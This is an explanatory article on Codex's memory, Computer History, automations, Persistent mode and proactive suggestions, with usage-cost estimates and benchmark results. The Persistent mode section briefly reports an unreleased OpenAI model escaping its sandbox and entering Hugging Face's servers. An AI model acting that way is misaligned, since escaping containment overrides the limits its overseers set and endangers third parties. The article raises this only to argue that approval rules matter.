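A summary can still be valuable to a thief. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* raised this concern about infostealers, malicious programs that search a computer for useful data and send it to an attacker. In September, *Dear diary*, from the security company Kaspersky, illustrated the problem with an invented diary in which the user reads the news at 8:00, then at 8:10 answers a named person's email about delivery dates and forwards the question to the logistics team. The real entry from MacStories is at least as detailed. An attacker who found such files would learn whom the user deals with and which documents matter without searching the whole disk.

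OpenAI's answer is that people choose to turn the feature on, decide which apps and websites it covers, and never have their private browsing recorded. Constantin described the consent process as more careful than in most launches. These measures reduce what goes into the files but don't protect the files once they exist. Encryption would help protect them, but OpenAI acknowledges that Computer History doesn't encrypt its memories.

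### From a record of work to a reusable skill

Computer History is also meant to find work that Codex could take over. Some timeline entries include a suggested skill (reusable instructions) or automation, based on tasks the user has repeated. For example, if someone exports the same figures every Friday and pastes them into the same report, the app might offer to turn those steps into a skill or run them on a schedule.

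Users can also ask for this themselves. The MacStories reviewer imagined finishing a task and telling Codex to turn it into a skill, though the article doesn't report a test of this. The reviewer found this the most interesting part of the feature because people who are busy with a task rarely stop to write instructions for automating it.

OpenAI already had a more deliberate way to do this. In June it documented Record & Replay, which, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), records a single demonstration of a workflow on a Mac and converts it into a skill. The user decides where the demonstration begins and ends, whereas with Computer History the model has to work out the task's boundaries from everything else the user was doing. In the MacStories entry, the image upload is mixed in with writing, messages and a visit to the settings, and the ten minutes ran out before the upload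 was complete, so a skill based on that entry alone would be missing its last step.

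## How does Codex continue work over days or weeks?

Codex can follow one task for days without running the whole time. It stops when there is nothing more to do, and an automation later restarts it in the same thread. The user usually sets this up by asking in ordinary words. Since August 2026, the related scheduled tasks in ChatGPT can also start when a message or a pull request arrives. That month, OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex would keep working until the user stopped it.

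### Automations before and after April

Before the April update, an automation combined instructions with a schedule and, optionally, a skill. Every run began in a new thread. The result went into a review queue, where the user could open it and continue the work by hand. In an early description of the feature, reposted by Alpha Insights, OpenAI listed some of its own uses: sorting new bug reports each day, summarising failed test runs, writing release briefings and checking for bugs.

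Some recurring jobs can start fresh each time. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a briefing on the last 24 hours of changes to a folder, and Tuesday's briefing doesn't depend on Monday's. On a pull request, though, a reviewer's comment on Wednesday often refers to a decision from Monday, and a run that starts fresh has to reconstruct that decision from whatever is on GitHub or on disk.

On 16 April, OpenAI added thread automations, which return to an existing thread. It kept the older kind, which it now calls standalone automations. *Automations*, an OpenAI documentation page from May 2026, recommends standalone automations for work that should be independent each time or that covers several projects. Their findings appear in an inbox called Triage, and Codex archives runs with nothing to report. A thread automation reports in the thread it returns to.

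Standalone runs can still benefit indirectly from earlier ones. Another of OpenAI's sample prompts has Codex read all its saved sessions from the previous day and improve any skills that caused trouble. Later runs then get the improved instructions, but not the state of an unfinished job.

### One cycle, from prompt to next wake-up

Suppose the developer from the earlier examples has finished a change with Codex's help and opens a pull request on Monday morning. In the same thread, the developer asks Codex to check every hour for comments on GitHub and for replies in the team's Slack channel, fix small problems, and stop when the team accepts the change. Codex can draft the automation's prompt from this request and choose between the two types of automation. It can also rewrite the prompt later if the job changes.

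Every run starts with the same prompt, so OpenAI advises users to make it "durable". It should cover what Codex does each time, how it decides whether anything is worth reporting, and when it should stop or ask for help. "See if the reviewer has answered my question" would be a poor prompt because it makes no sense after the first answer.

The thread then goes idle. Codex isn't calling the model, so the thread uses none of the developer's allowance, but Codex also isn't watching Slack. If a reviewer replies at 10:01, Codex won't find the reply until 11:00.

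At 11:00 the schedule wakes the thread. The model receives the saved prompt along with the thread's history, including Monday's discussion and the results of earlier commands. Codex then works in its usual loop, using the GitHub plugin to check for comments and the Slack plugin to check for replies. If a reviewer wants one more test, Codex can write it, run the test suite and report the result in the thread. If a reviewer questions the whole design, a well-written prompt would have Codex leave the answer to the developer. Most of the time Codex will probably find nothing new and stop after a short check.

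A recurring schedule sets the next wake-up in advance, but Codex can also change an automation's timing. OpenAI said in the launch post that Codex could also schedule future work for itself. If the only reviewer writes on Tuesday that they are away until Thursday, Codex could move the next check to Thursday morning and avoid pointless runs before then. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how Codex decides when to come back, so it's safer for users to specify the timing if it matters to them.

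How often an automation should run depends on how quickly the thing it follows can change. Daniel Vaughan's *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026), written on launch day, suggests every five minutes for a software build in progress and once a day, at 9:00, for a summary of the team's work. His *Thread Automation Recipes* (2026), written the next day, quotes OpenAI's best-practice guide: "skills define the method, automations define the schedule". For the pull request, a skill could contain the team's procedure for answering reviewers, so the automation's prompt could be short.

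OpenAI recommends trying the prompt by hand before scheduling it, then reading the first few outputs. These checks matter because a mistake in a scheduled prompt repeats on every run. For example, if an hourly prompt makes Codex post a slightly annoying comment, Codex will post one every hour.

### Where the work happens

As of May 2026, an automation tied to a project ran on the user's own computer. The Codex app had to be running, and the project had to be on disk. OpenAI says in its training material on automations that local ones work best when the laptop is awake.

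In practice, this limits the promise of work "across days or weeks". If the developer closes the laptop at 5 p.m., Codex won't check the pull request overnight, and a colleague in another time zone may wait until morning for a reply. OpenAI's May documentation doesn't cover what happens to a run that comes due while the computer is asleep. Users who need every run to happen have to keep the computer on.

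In the early description that Alpha Insights reposted, OpenAI said it was building cloud-based triggers so that Codex could run continuously, "not just when your computer is open". Codex already had a cloud version, but the May documentation on automations describes local runs.

Running locally also means Codex may edit the same files as the user. For projects that use Git, the user can choose whether a standalone automation works in the main project folder or in a *worktree*, a second working copy of the project. In the main folder, Codex can change a file the user is still working on. A worktree avoids this, but frequent runs can leave many worktrees behind, which OpenAI advises users to clear by archiving old runs.

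### When a thread outgrows its context

Each run adds text to the thread: the prompt, the results from GitHub and Slack, and any actions Codex takes in response. On a long job, Codex eventually has to compact the thread, and the automation then works from a summary of the earlier history.

Losing details to compaction matters most when Codex can't get them back. A reviewer's comment is still on GitHub, so Codex can read it again. But if the developer said on Monday that nobody should rename a certain function, that remark may exist only in the thread, where compaction could drop it. Instructions like that are safer in the automation's prompt, which Codex receives on every run.

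OpenAI's white paper *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* gives similar advice for long threads in general. It recommends keeping memory outside the conversation because message history isn't always enough. It suggests, for example, a "vault", which is a folder with a to-do list and subfolders for people, projects, notes and the agent's own material. Codex can read the relevant file when it resumes work and update it before it stops. Unlike Codex's automatic memory files, the vault is designed by the user, who can treat it as the main record of the job.

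A frequent automation may also interfere with that automatic memory, because a thread must be idle for six hours before Codex extracts memories from it. If scheduled runs count as activity, which seems likely, a thread that runs every hour around the clock won't qualify until the automation ends. Until then, no new memories from it would be available to other threads. The developer who closes the laptop every evening avoids this problem because the thread is idle all night.

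### What five days of checking costs

A run uses part of the same allowance as the user's other Codex work, and the amount depends on the model, the length of the context and how much Codex does. Some users have little allowance to spare. In June 2026, OpenAI described the $20-a-month Plus plan as enough for "a few focused coding sessions each week" and said Pro offered five or twenty times as much usage.

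Suppose the laptop is awake from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and Codex checks the pull request on the hour, including at 9 and 5. That makes nine runs a day and 45 from Monday to Friday. For illustration, suppose also that the thread already holds 60,000 tokens of work when the automation starts, that each run adds 2,000, and that a standalone run would need 15,000 to read its instructions, the pull request and the recent Slack messages.

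| | Continuing the thread | Starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs in five days** | 45 | 45 |
| **Tokens in the first run** | 62,000 | 15,000 |
| **Tokens in the last run** | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| **Total over all runs** | 4.77 million | 0.675 million |
| **Monday's discussion in context** | Yes | No |

Under these assumptions, the model processes about seven times as much text when Codex continues the thread, because every run includes the whole history again, even if it finds that nobody has replied. The table counts that history once per run, but Codex usually calls the model several times in a run, which would raise both totals. AI companies often charge less for text that their systems have processed recently, so the difference in allowance used could be smaller than the difference in tokens.

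A continuing thread does save Codex from having to rediscover things. Suppose four of the 45 runs find a comment that requires a code change. The continuing thread already contains the explanation that the tests need a local copy of the database, so Codex can start on the change. A standalone run might have to study the code again and repeat the failed attempts, unless the explanation is in memory or AGENTS.md. If that took an extra 60,000 tokens each time, the four runs would add 240,000, bringing the standalone total to 915,000, still less than a fifth of the continuing thread's total.

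So the thread probably uses more tokens than it saves when most runs find nothing. But the developer doesn't have to explain the same thing twice, and Codex's answer to a reviewer on Thursday is more likely to agree with what it did on Monday. Those benefits can easily be worth the allowance it uses.

Checking less often reduces token use more than proportionally, because the thread also stays shorter. With three runs a day instead of nine, the total for the continuing thread falls to 1.14 million tokens, less than a quarter of what it was. A check every five minutes would mean 97 runs a day, and if each added 2,000 tokens, the thread would fill a 500,000-token window by late morning on Wednesday. Users can also choose a model and a level of reasoning effort for each automation, and a small model should be able to tell whether anybody has replied.

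### Starting when a message arrives

Repeated checking, or *polling*, is wasteful when replies are rare. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI introduced an alternative for paying ChatGPT users, who can schedule a task to start when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. On the same day, it opened the upgraded scheduling tool to free accounts, but without these triggers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*).

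Event-triggered tasks run in ChatGPT Work and aren't a new kind of Codex automation, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI still says in its late November 2026 help page, *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, that Codex uses separate automations. Willison (2026) points out in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that Work is two products, one that runs in the cloud and one that works on the user's computer through the desktop app. He lists scheduled prompts as a feature of the cloud version.

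To create an event-triggered task, the user connects the account, opens Work, and describes the event and what ChatGPT should do about it. ChatGPT turns this into a trigger, a condition and a prompt for the user to review. As of late November, the available events were:

- **Gmail:** a new message, which the user can filter by sender or subject.
- **Slack:** a new message in a channel to which the user has added @ChatGPT.
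- **GitHub:** supported pull request activity in a repository the user has authorised.

Users could create these tasks on the web or in supported mobile apps. The desktop app could display existing ones but couldn't create them or change their triggers.

In the pull request example, suppose the reviewers leave 12 comments over the five days. A GitHub trigger would start at most 12 runs instead of 45, and the developer wouldn't have to wait for the next hourly run. But the triggered task runs in Work, without the Codex thread where the developer and Codex wrote the change. The trigger is a good way to learn about a comment and prepare a reply, though the developer would still want the Codex thread for a fix that depends on the local database.

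In a Slack channel with 200 messages a day, a trigger could also start far more runs than an hourly check would, most of them for messages unrelated to the task. OpenAI limits each user to 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all tasks, and may group several events into one run. The daily limit is 24 times the hourly limit, so a badly chosen trigger could keep starting 30 runs an hour all day.

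Tasks on an ordinary schedule have tighter limits. As of late November, paying users could run them at most once an hour. Plus subscribers could have five active tasks at a time, and Pro subscribers could have 15. OpenAI also warns that a completed task in Chat may count against a user's allowance even when it posts no update, because the model still has to check.

A task may need approval to send a message or change data in another service, in which case it pauses until the user has reviewed the action. For example, a reviewer's question at 2 a.m. could trigger a task that drafts an answer but can't post it until the developer wakes up and approves it. As of May, Codex's own automations instead ran without approval requests wherever the organisation's policy allowed it, within the limits of the user's sandbox settings.

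### Persistent mode

In all these features, the user chooses the task. OpenAI has also worked on a version in which Codex would find its own next task. WIRED reported on 27 August 2026 that the public code for Codex's command-line program contained an unfinished feature called "Persistent mode". Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (2026) noted that the report appeared as early test builds of the next version began to circulate.

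In the August code, the user turned the mode on from the reasoning effort menu, with an option to continue working until put to sleep. Codex would wake up, check on its work, act if necessary and go back to sleep. It would normally check every one to three minutes, and less often when progress was slow. Before each sleep it had to record its goal, the latest status, the conditions for finishing and the time of the next check. These notes would help with the compaction problem by keeping the essential facts about the job in one place for when Codex resumed.

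The bigger change is that Codex would look for more work after finishing a task. A thread automation for a pull request has nothing left to do once the team accepts the change. In Persistent mode, Codex would keep the thread open and create follow-up tasks for itself, and it could message the user without being asked, according to TIC's en la Web's *OpenAI quiere un Codex que no para nunca* (2026). For instance, it might update the documentation or look for the same bug elsewhere. WIRED reported that the mode would still require approval for changes outside the user's own systems.

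Checking this often could use a lot of allowance. A check every three minutes comes to 480 a day, and one every minute to 1,440, compared with nine in the pull request example. Checking less often during quiet periods would reduce those numbers, but an agent that can always find another task may have few quiet periods.

TIC's en la Web also objected to the timing. A few weeks earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and gotten into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had described that model as highly persistent. The incident involved a different system, so it doesn't show that Persistent mode would behave the same way. But it makes the approval rule more important, because a model that keeps looking for ways to continue has more chances to try something the user wouldn't allow.

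TIC's en la Web reported that OpenAI confirmed it was testing the mode internally and said it had no immediate plans to release it. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about the mode but received no reply before publishing its article. Citing WIRED, Gizmodo added that command-line features tend to reach other versions of Codex later, so the desktop app could get this one too. No launch had been reported by early December 2026, but OpenAI often changes Codex without a separate announcement, so it is unclear whether any users have the mode.

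## How does Codex decide what to suggest next?

Codex suggests tasks when the user starts or returns to the app, basing them on the user's projects, connected plugins and memories. OpenAI has published little about how Codex chooses from this material, though users have found some clues in the logs on their own computers.

OpenAI's *Codex app settings*, a documentation page from June 2026, describes context-aware suggestions in one sentence as a way to bring up follow-ups and tasks the user may want to resume. According to a user's forum post, *If your Codex is making unexpected requests*, the suggestions appear on the page for starting a new session.

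### A suggestion waits, an automation runs

Suppose a colleague comments on the developer's pull request overnight. With an automation, Codex may fix the problem before the developer has seen the comment, whereas with a suggestion, it proposes addressing the comment and starts work only if the developer accepts.

An automation also requires someone to know in advance what to check. Suggestions can cover things nobody thought to schedule, such as a question in a document the developer last opened two weeks ago.

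Codex waits for the user before starting a suggested task, but it produces the suggestion without being asked. To do so, it has to call a model and may have to read connected apps.

### OpenAI's example, step by step

OpenAI's example from the April announcement starts with open comments in Google Docs that require the user's attention. A long document can have dozens of comments, many meant for other people, so Codex has to work out which ones concern the user. OpenAI doesn't explain how it does this, but obvious clues would be a mention of the user's name or a comment on a paragraph the user wrote.

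Codex then pulls related material from Slack, Notion and the codebase. Suppose the comment is "Does the export still time out?" Codex can't tell from the comment alone which export the commenter means or whether anyone has fixed it. It might identify the export from a Slack conversation, find the deadline for fixing it in a Notion page, and check the code to see whether the fix is in place. With all three, Codex could suggest something more useful than "reply to this comment", such as telling the commenter that the fix is done and pointing to the change.

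In the last step, Codex produces a prioritised list of actions. It isn't clear from the announcement whether this list is the suggestion, or whether Codex first suggests a task such as "go through your open comments" and compiles the list after the user accepts. In the first case, Codex reads all four sources before the user has done anything except open the app. In the second, it might need to read much less to make the suggestion.

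### What Slack, Gmail and Notion can add

A plugin reads a service through an account that the user has connected. According to OpenAI's release notes from September 2026, queries in the Data plugin, which analyses business data, use the connected account's existing permissions, and an automation triggered by an event in another app needs an account with access to that event. The Slack, Gmail and Notion plugins presumably work this way too. If so, Codex could read a private Slack channel that the user belongs to, but not one that only the user's manager can open. Two developers on the same project could also get different suggestions because they have access to different conversations.

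Slack is probably the best of the three for recent requests and decisions. People often post requests for small changes in a channel and never add them to the team's task list. Users have to add @ChatGPT to a channel for event-triggered tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say that they have to do so for suggestions.

Gmail can add requests from people outside the team, such as customers and suppliers, though OpenAI's example doesn't include it. Since 28 August, OpenAI has let users on supported paid plans connect several Gmail accounts to ChatGPT, which can search work and personal inboxes in the same conversation. OpenAI hasn't said whether Codex also uses every connected inbox for its suggestions. If it does, personal items such as a dentist's reminder could appear alongside work items such as a bug report.

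Many teams keep plans, specifications and meeting notes in Notion. These change more slowly than Slack messages and are more likely to include a deadline or the reason for a decision. Since late July, users have been able to sign in to Notion with their ChatGPT account, which gives Notion their name, email address and profile picture. Users must separately review and approve the plugin's access before ChatGPT or Codex can read any pages.

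### An invented morning list

The list below is an invented example of what the developer might see on a Wednesday morning with all these services connected and memory turned on.

| | Suggested task | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Answer the product manager's question about how to undo the database change | A comment in Google Docs, and a release plan in Notion that gives tomorrow as the release date |
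| **2** | Write the extra test a reviewer asked for yesterday | A Slack message, the codebase (which has no such test), and a memory that the tests need a local copy of the database |
| **3** | Draft a reply to a customer whose export fails | An email in Gmail, and the code that sets the maximum size of an export |

The release date in Notion is the only reason to put the product manager's question first. Without the Notion plugin, Codex might well start with the customer. A developer who also handles support might prefer that order anyway.

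If the reviewer phoned to withdraw the request for a test, Codex would have no record of the call, and the second suggestion would be out of date. This mistake does fairly little harm because the developer can just ignore the suggestion. An omission is harder to notice. The most urgent comment might be in a document Codex never opened, and the developer couldn't tell that from a list of three tasks. The developer can use the list to get started but shouldn't assume it covers everything due that day.

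Because of the delay before extraction, Tuesday afternoon's session may also be missing from memory when Codex prepares Wednesday's suggestions. Codex would then have to find evidence of that work in the project itself.

### ChatGPT Pulse, the forerunner

Before the Codex desktop app existed, OpenAI had tried giving users daily help they hadn't requested. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (25 September 2025) announced a preview of Pulse for Pro users on mobile. Each night, ChatGPT went through the user's memory, past chats and feedback and researched topics it expected to be useful. The next day, it showed the results as a set of cards. One student planning time off in Taiwan got advice on timing trips around the release of train tickets.

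Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) pointed out that taking the initiative could make ChatGPT a better assistant and also encourage people to hand over more private data. Codex creates the same incentive, because connecting more services gives it more information to base suggestions on.

Users could steer Pulse by requesting topics for the next day or rating cards with a thumbs up or down, and they could view or delete their past feedback. OpenAI said many of the students who tested Pulse early began to find it useful once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. It also warned that Pulse could make unhelpful suggestions, such as tips for a project the user had already completed.

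OpenAI later decided to retire Pulse and move daily updates into scheduled tasks. It explained in its help page *ChatGPT Pulse* that proactive features were most useful when they were personalised, led to action and could be steered by the user. Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team offered a replacement prompt, which a user reposted in the forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*. The prompt schedules a briefing of four to six items for 8:00 a.m. Eastern time and ranks logical next steps on recent projects first.

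A Codex user can write a similar prompt for an automation. Writing one takes more effort than waiting for suggestions, but the user decides what counts as important and can change the order when it is wrong.

### What OpenAI hasn't explained

Neither the June settings page nor OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes up to 30 October 2026 explain how Codex ranks possible suggestions, how often it reads connected apps, whether it reads them before the user opens the app, or whether it learns from dismissed suggestions.

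The most detailed evidence comes from *Codex Desktop background ambient/personalized suggestions appear to consume quota* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum by a Windows user who examined the local logs. On 29 June, this user started Codex at about 8:29 a.m. and didn't give it a task. Between 8:30 and 9:48, the logs recorded 69 requests to GPT-5.4, none of which belonged to a thread in the app's sidebar. The prompt contained instructions to produce "0 to 3 hyperpersonalized suggestions" for a local project and to learn the user's goals by "deeply viewing their connected apps". Similar requests for the project began again at around 10:06.

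This is one person's reading of the logs, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. But the times and the wording of the prompt fit the feature closely, and the other forum post also describes background requests after a restart. If the account is right, Codex starts preparing suggestions about a minute after the app opens and does so again while the app stays open. One set of suggestions can take several calls to the model, so the 69 requests may have produced fewer than 69 sets.

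It's unclear whether Codex reads connected apps earlier than that, because the logs cover activity on the user's computer and wouldn't show any preparation done entirely on OpenAI's servers. The prompt included an instruction to look at connected apps, but the post doesn't show which ones the model opened, if any.

Gmail and Google Calendar were off by default in Pulse, and users had to turn on "Allow proactive activity" in the app's settings to let ChatGPT read them in the background. The June page on Codex doesn't describe a similar choice for each plugin. Someone who connects Gmail to find an old message may not expect Codex to check it every morning, and the documentation doesn't specify whether it will.

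The part of the prompt that the user quoted contains no scoring rule for ranking suggestions. The model may simply judge which are most useful, although the rest of the prompt could contain more specific instructions. The minimum of zero suggestions is sensible because it lets Codex suggest nothing when it finds nothing worthwhile.

OpenAI doesn't describe a way to rate Codex suggestions like the one in Pulse. Codex could still learn indirectly from suggestions a user accepts, because each presumably starts an ordinary thread that Codex can later turn into a memory that influences future suggestions. An ignored suggestion leaves no thread, so Codex could suggest the same unwanted task again unless OpenAI records dismissals separately.

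Preparing suggestions can also use up a user's allowance or cost money. The Windows user's allowance fell by around 20 percent within a five-hour window, which the user attributed to these background requests. The other user had signed in with an API key. OpenAI charges API-key users for the tokens Codex uses, so that user pays for the requests even without accepting a suggestion. Both users seem to have discovered the feature only after noticing the usage.

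### Suggestions in the app in late 2026

Codex still has its own view in the merged desktop app, and OpenAI described its workflows as unchanged in late November. Context-aware suggestions should therefore still appear when a user starts or returns to that view, although the page doesn't mention them by name. By then OpenAI had added several other features that are easy to confuse with them:

| Feature | Where it appears | What it draws on | What the user gets |
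|---|---|---|---|
| **Context-aware suggestions** (April) | Codex, on starting or returning | Projects, connected plugins and memory | Tasks to start or resume |
| **Homepage suggestions** (August) | ChatGPT's homepage, for eligible paid users | Past conversations and connected tools | Personalised suggestions |
| **Composer predictions** (October, beta) | The message box of a Codex thread, for Pro users | The conversation in that thread | A draft of the user's next message |

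Computer History can also suggest skills and automations, based on work the user has repeated on screen.

Composer predictions are the most limited of these. After finishing a change, Codex might suggest "Now run the tests" as the user's next message. Pressing Tab puts the text in the message box, but the user still has to send it. OpenAI doesn't count the predictions against usage limits during the beta, so they avoid the problem the forum users reported with suggestions.

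OpenAI has gone much further with *dots*, agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. It introduced them for some paying users on 29 September and extended them to Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI says in a post from that day, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes*, that a dot can use connected apps to find changes the user may have missed, take on ongoing responsibilities, and start or manage a task in Codex. For example, a dot might find a bug that could disrupt a product launch and help fix it, whereas a context-aware suggestion would only propose the fix.

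OpenAI says that dots check with the user before important actions. Users can also see what their dot is working on and what it is monitoring in the background. In June, the Windows user had asked for similar visibility, including a record of when Codex prepared suggestions, how much allowance it used and whether it read connected apps.

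## Is there evidence that memory and suggestions help?

Researchers have found benefits from both memory and proactive suggestions, though mostly in systems other than Codex. Memory helps most when a task depends on a fact the agent can't find elsewhere. The gains are small on ordinary coding tasks, and memory sometimes makes an agent fail at a task it could do without it. Programmers are more open to suggestions at natural breaks in their work than in the middle of a task.

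### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI reported no comparison at launch of Codex's times and results on the same tasks with memory on and off, and it doesn't appear to have published one since. Such a comparison would be the obvious way to test its launch claims about speed and quality.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that weekly Codex users had grown more than sixfold since February, and that data analysis, research and document creation were the fastest-growing tasks among knowledge workers. This growth suggests that people find Codex useful, but it can't show what memory contributed, especially as memory was off by default.

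### Codex with the right notes

The closest thing to a test on Codex is *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 376 coding tasks from GitHub, each related to a task that an agent had already attempted. Codex, running the model GPT-5.3 Codex, tried them first with no information about the earlier task and then with a summary of it averaging about 217 tokens. Claude Code, a competing agent from Anthropic, did the same.

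| | Codex, no summary | Codex, with summary | Claude Code, no summary | Claude Code, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks solved** | 22.6% | 23.9% | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| **Tokens per task** | 858,000 | 719,000 | 1,702,000 | 1,353,000 |
| **Time per task** | 349 seconds | 362 seconds | 344 seconds | 281 seconds |
| **Cost per task** | $0.31 | $0.27 | $0.67 | $0.55 |

Codex solved 90 tasks instead of 85, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It used 16 percent fewer tokens but took slightly longer, so for Codex this experiment is better evidence of lower cost than of greater speed. Claude Code gained more, solving 14 more tasks and taking almost a fifth less time.

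The researchers chose the relevant summary for each task. Codex's memory is harder to get right, because one model first has to save the right fact and another has to look it up at the right moment. Zhu and colleagues report that badly chosen context brought limited benefits or made results worse. But their summaries weren't ideal, because they came from Claude Code's earlier attempts and the researchers didn't filter out the poor ones. Codex's memory can also include corrections from the user, which these summaries couldn't.

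### When the memory system has to choose

*VibeMemBench* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, tests whether past experience helps models separately from whether they can find it. For each of its 111 coding tasks, experience from earlier work in the same project had helped a reference model. When the researchers gave that experience directly to five other models, four solved more tasks, by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, but none of those gains was large enough to rule out chance.

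The researchers then had four existing memory systems select material from the project's history. They tried each system with three models, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the agent did no better than it had without memory. Most of the losses were small enough to be due to chance, which suggests that memory made no clear difference. The model GLM-5 had the clearest loss, falling from 55.0 to 49.5 percent with Mem0's system. The researchers attributed most of the trouble to the form of the records, which contained too much raw transcript.

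Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results in *MemDev-Bench*. They had Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, work through a project's earlier tasks in order while one of five memory systems built up notes. The agent then attempted a new task with those notes.

On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it solved 35.3 percent without memory and up to 42.6 percent with it. The average gain was 3.5 points when the history mixed related and unrelated work, as a real project's history does. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, this mixed history lowered success from 94.0 to 93.5 percent. If those averages hold for all 344 tasks in the set, memory would add roughly five solved tasks and lose one, a net gain of about one percentage point. This estimate is rough because results varied by a few points between identical runs.

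Chen and colleagues also read failures on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. In 115 of these failures, memory had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage of the work, sometimes after finding the correct file. In other cases it kept following a memory that the evidence in front of it contradicted.

For instance, suppose Codex remembers that the developer once fixed a slow export by raising a time limit. A different export is now slow because of a badly written database query. Codex might raise the limit again instead of fixing the query.

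Unrelated history tended to make such failures more common, but it did not much change how often memory helped the agent solve a task it would otherwise have failed. On tasks the agent usually solved, the average rate of harm rose from 2.5 to 3.7 percent. This raises some concern about Codex, because it keeps memories from every project in one folder.

Chen and colleagues also tried giving the agent the complete records of its earlier work instead of notes. It then needed about a third fewer steps, apparently because the notes had left out details such as failed attempts and test results, which the agent had to rediscover. But on the harder tasks, the agent had to read two and a half to five times as much input text with the full records. Codex users face a similar trade-off when they choose between memory and an automation that continues a thread.

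The exact percentages probably don't apply to Codex's own memory. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Codex was the first of them to use an agent, rather than ordinary code, to maintain its long-term memory. Codex can also search its memory during a task, whereas the memory systems in *VibeMemBench* supplied one record before the agent started. The kinds of failure seem more likely to carry over, because Codex also gives a model old text and relies on the model to judge whether the text still applies.

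### Facts that aren't in the code

Coding benchmarks may understate the value of memory, because an agent can in principle solve most of their tasks from the code and a description of the problem. But in the running example, the explanation about the test database may exist only in the developer's head and in Monday's thread.

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built tasks of this second kind for agents in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer might agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent would have to pay it in a later session without being told the amount again. The researchers checked that the necessary fact wasn't available anywhere else, so agents without memory never succeeded. With memory, they succeeded on 55 to 100 percent of the simplest tasks, depending on the domain and the type of memory.

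The researchers then tested tasks in which users changed their minds. In the main experiment, agents that retrieved passages similar to the current request succeeded on only 35 to 70 percent of these tasks, because they got the old and new values together with no sign of which was newer. Agents whose memory overwrote old facts succeeded on 75 to 100 percent, and agents with a running summary that a model rewrote after each session succeeded on 70 to 100 percent.

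Combining an overwriting store with retrieval didn't help. Agents with both scored 50 to 80 percent because retrieval brought back values that the store had replaced.

Codex's design looks a little like that combination. Its sub-agent rewrites the merged memory file, but the model can also open summaries of individual old threads. If the team changes the tests so they no longer need a local database, the merged file might be correct while a summary from two weeks earlier still includes instructions to set one up. How often this happens is unknown.

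An up-to-date memory helps only if the agent uses it. In the tests of changed facts, retrieval supplied the correct latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number may be slightly higher, because the automatic check missed some uses where the agent reformatted the value. These agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is old by late-2026 standards, though Mishra and Mishra saw the same general pattern in a brief check with Claude Sonnet 5.

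### How much do written instructions help?

OpenAI's claim about quality compares memory with extensive custom instructions, so the claim's significance depends on how much those instructions help. Research so far suggests that they improve an agent's success rate surprisingly little.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, including Codex with GPT-5.2 and Codex with GPT-5.1 mini. It used 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written files such as AGENTS.md. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which wasn't statistically significant. Model-written files lowered the success rate slightly and raised costs by more than 20 percent.

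The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which accounts for much of the extra cost.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports more encouraging results on efficiency. Average running time and output were both about 20 percent lower with the file. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

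*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) revisited the question with newer models. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58.8 percent of its attempts without AGENTS.md and 56.9 percent with it. But Codex attempted only 17 tasks, three times each, and a study of that size would fail to detect even a 30-percentage-point difference almost half the time.

Khatri's reading of the near misses is more informative than the percentages. The agents usually failed because they built a feature badly, not because they lacked a fact about the project, so memory would not have prevented those failures.

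One project, which resembles the running example, was an exception. Its AGENTS.md included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished almost a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex did not save a similar amount of time.

Matching extensive custom instructions may therefore be easier than it sounds, at least for solving the task. However, these studies mostly measured whether the finished code passed hidden tests. Many custom instructions concern other things, such as how long an explanation should be or which of two acceptable styles the team prefers. Memory could save a user a lot of irritation over such preferences without changing these benchmark scores.

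### Do programmers want unasked suggestions?

The experiments on suggestions involved real programmers, but most of the assistants commented on code the person was already writing, whereas Codex suggests whole tasks.

In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that offered suggestions unasked. Both used GPT-4o. With suggestions, the share of tests that the students' code passed rose by about 12 to 18 percent, depending on the version. Part of that gain may not come from the unprompted suggestions, because only the assistant that offered them could see the students' code.

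The students' opinion of the assistant depended heavily on how often it made suggestions. When it waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, 90 percent preferred it to ordinary chat. Only 47 percent preferred a version that waited 5 seconds and showed more suggestions at a time, even though it also improved test results by about 12 percent.

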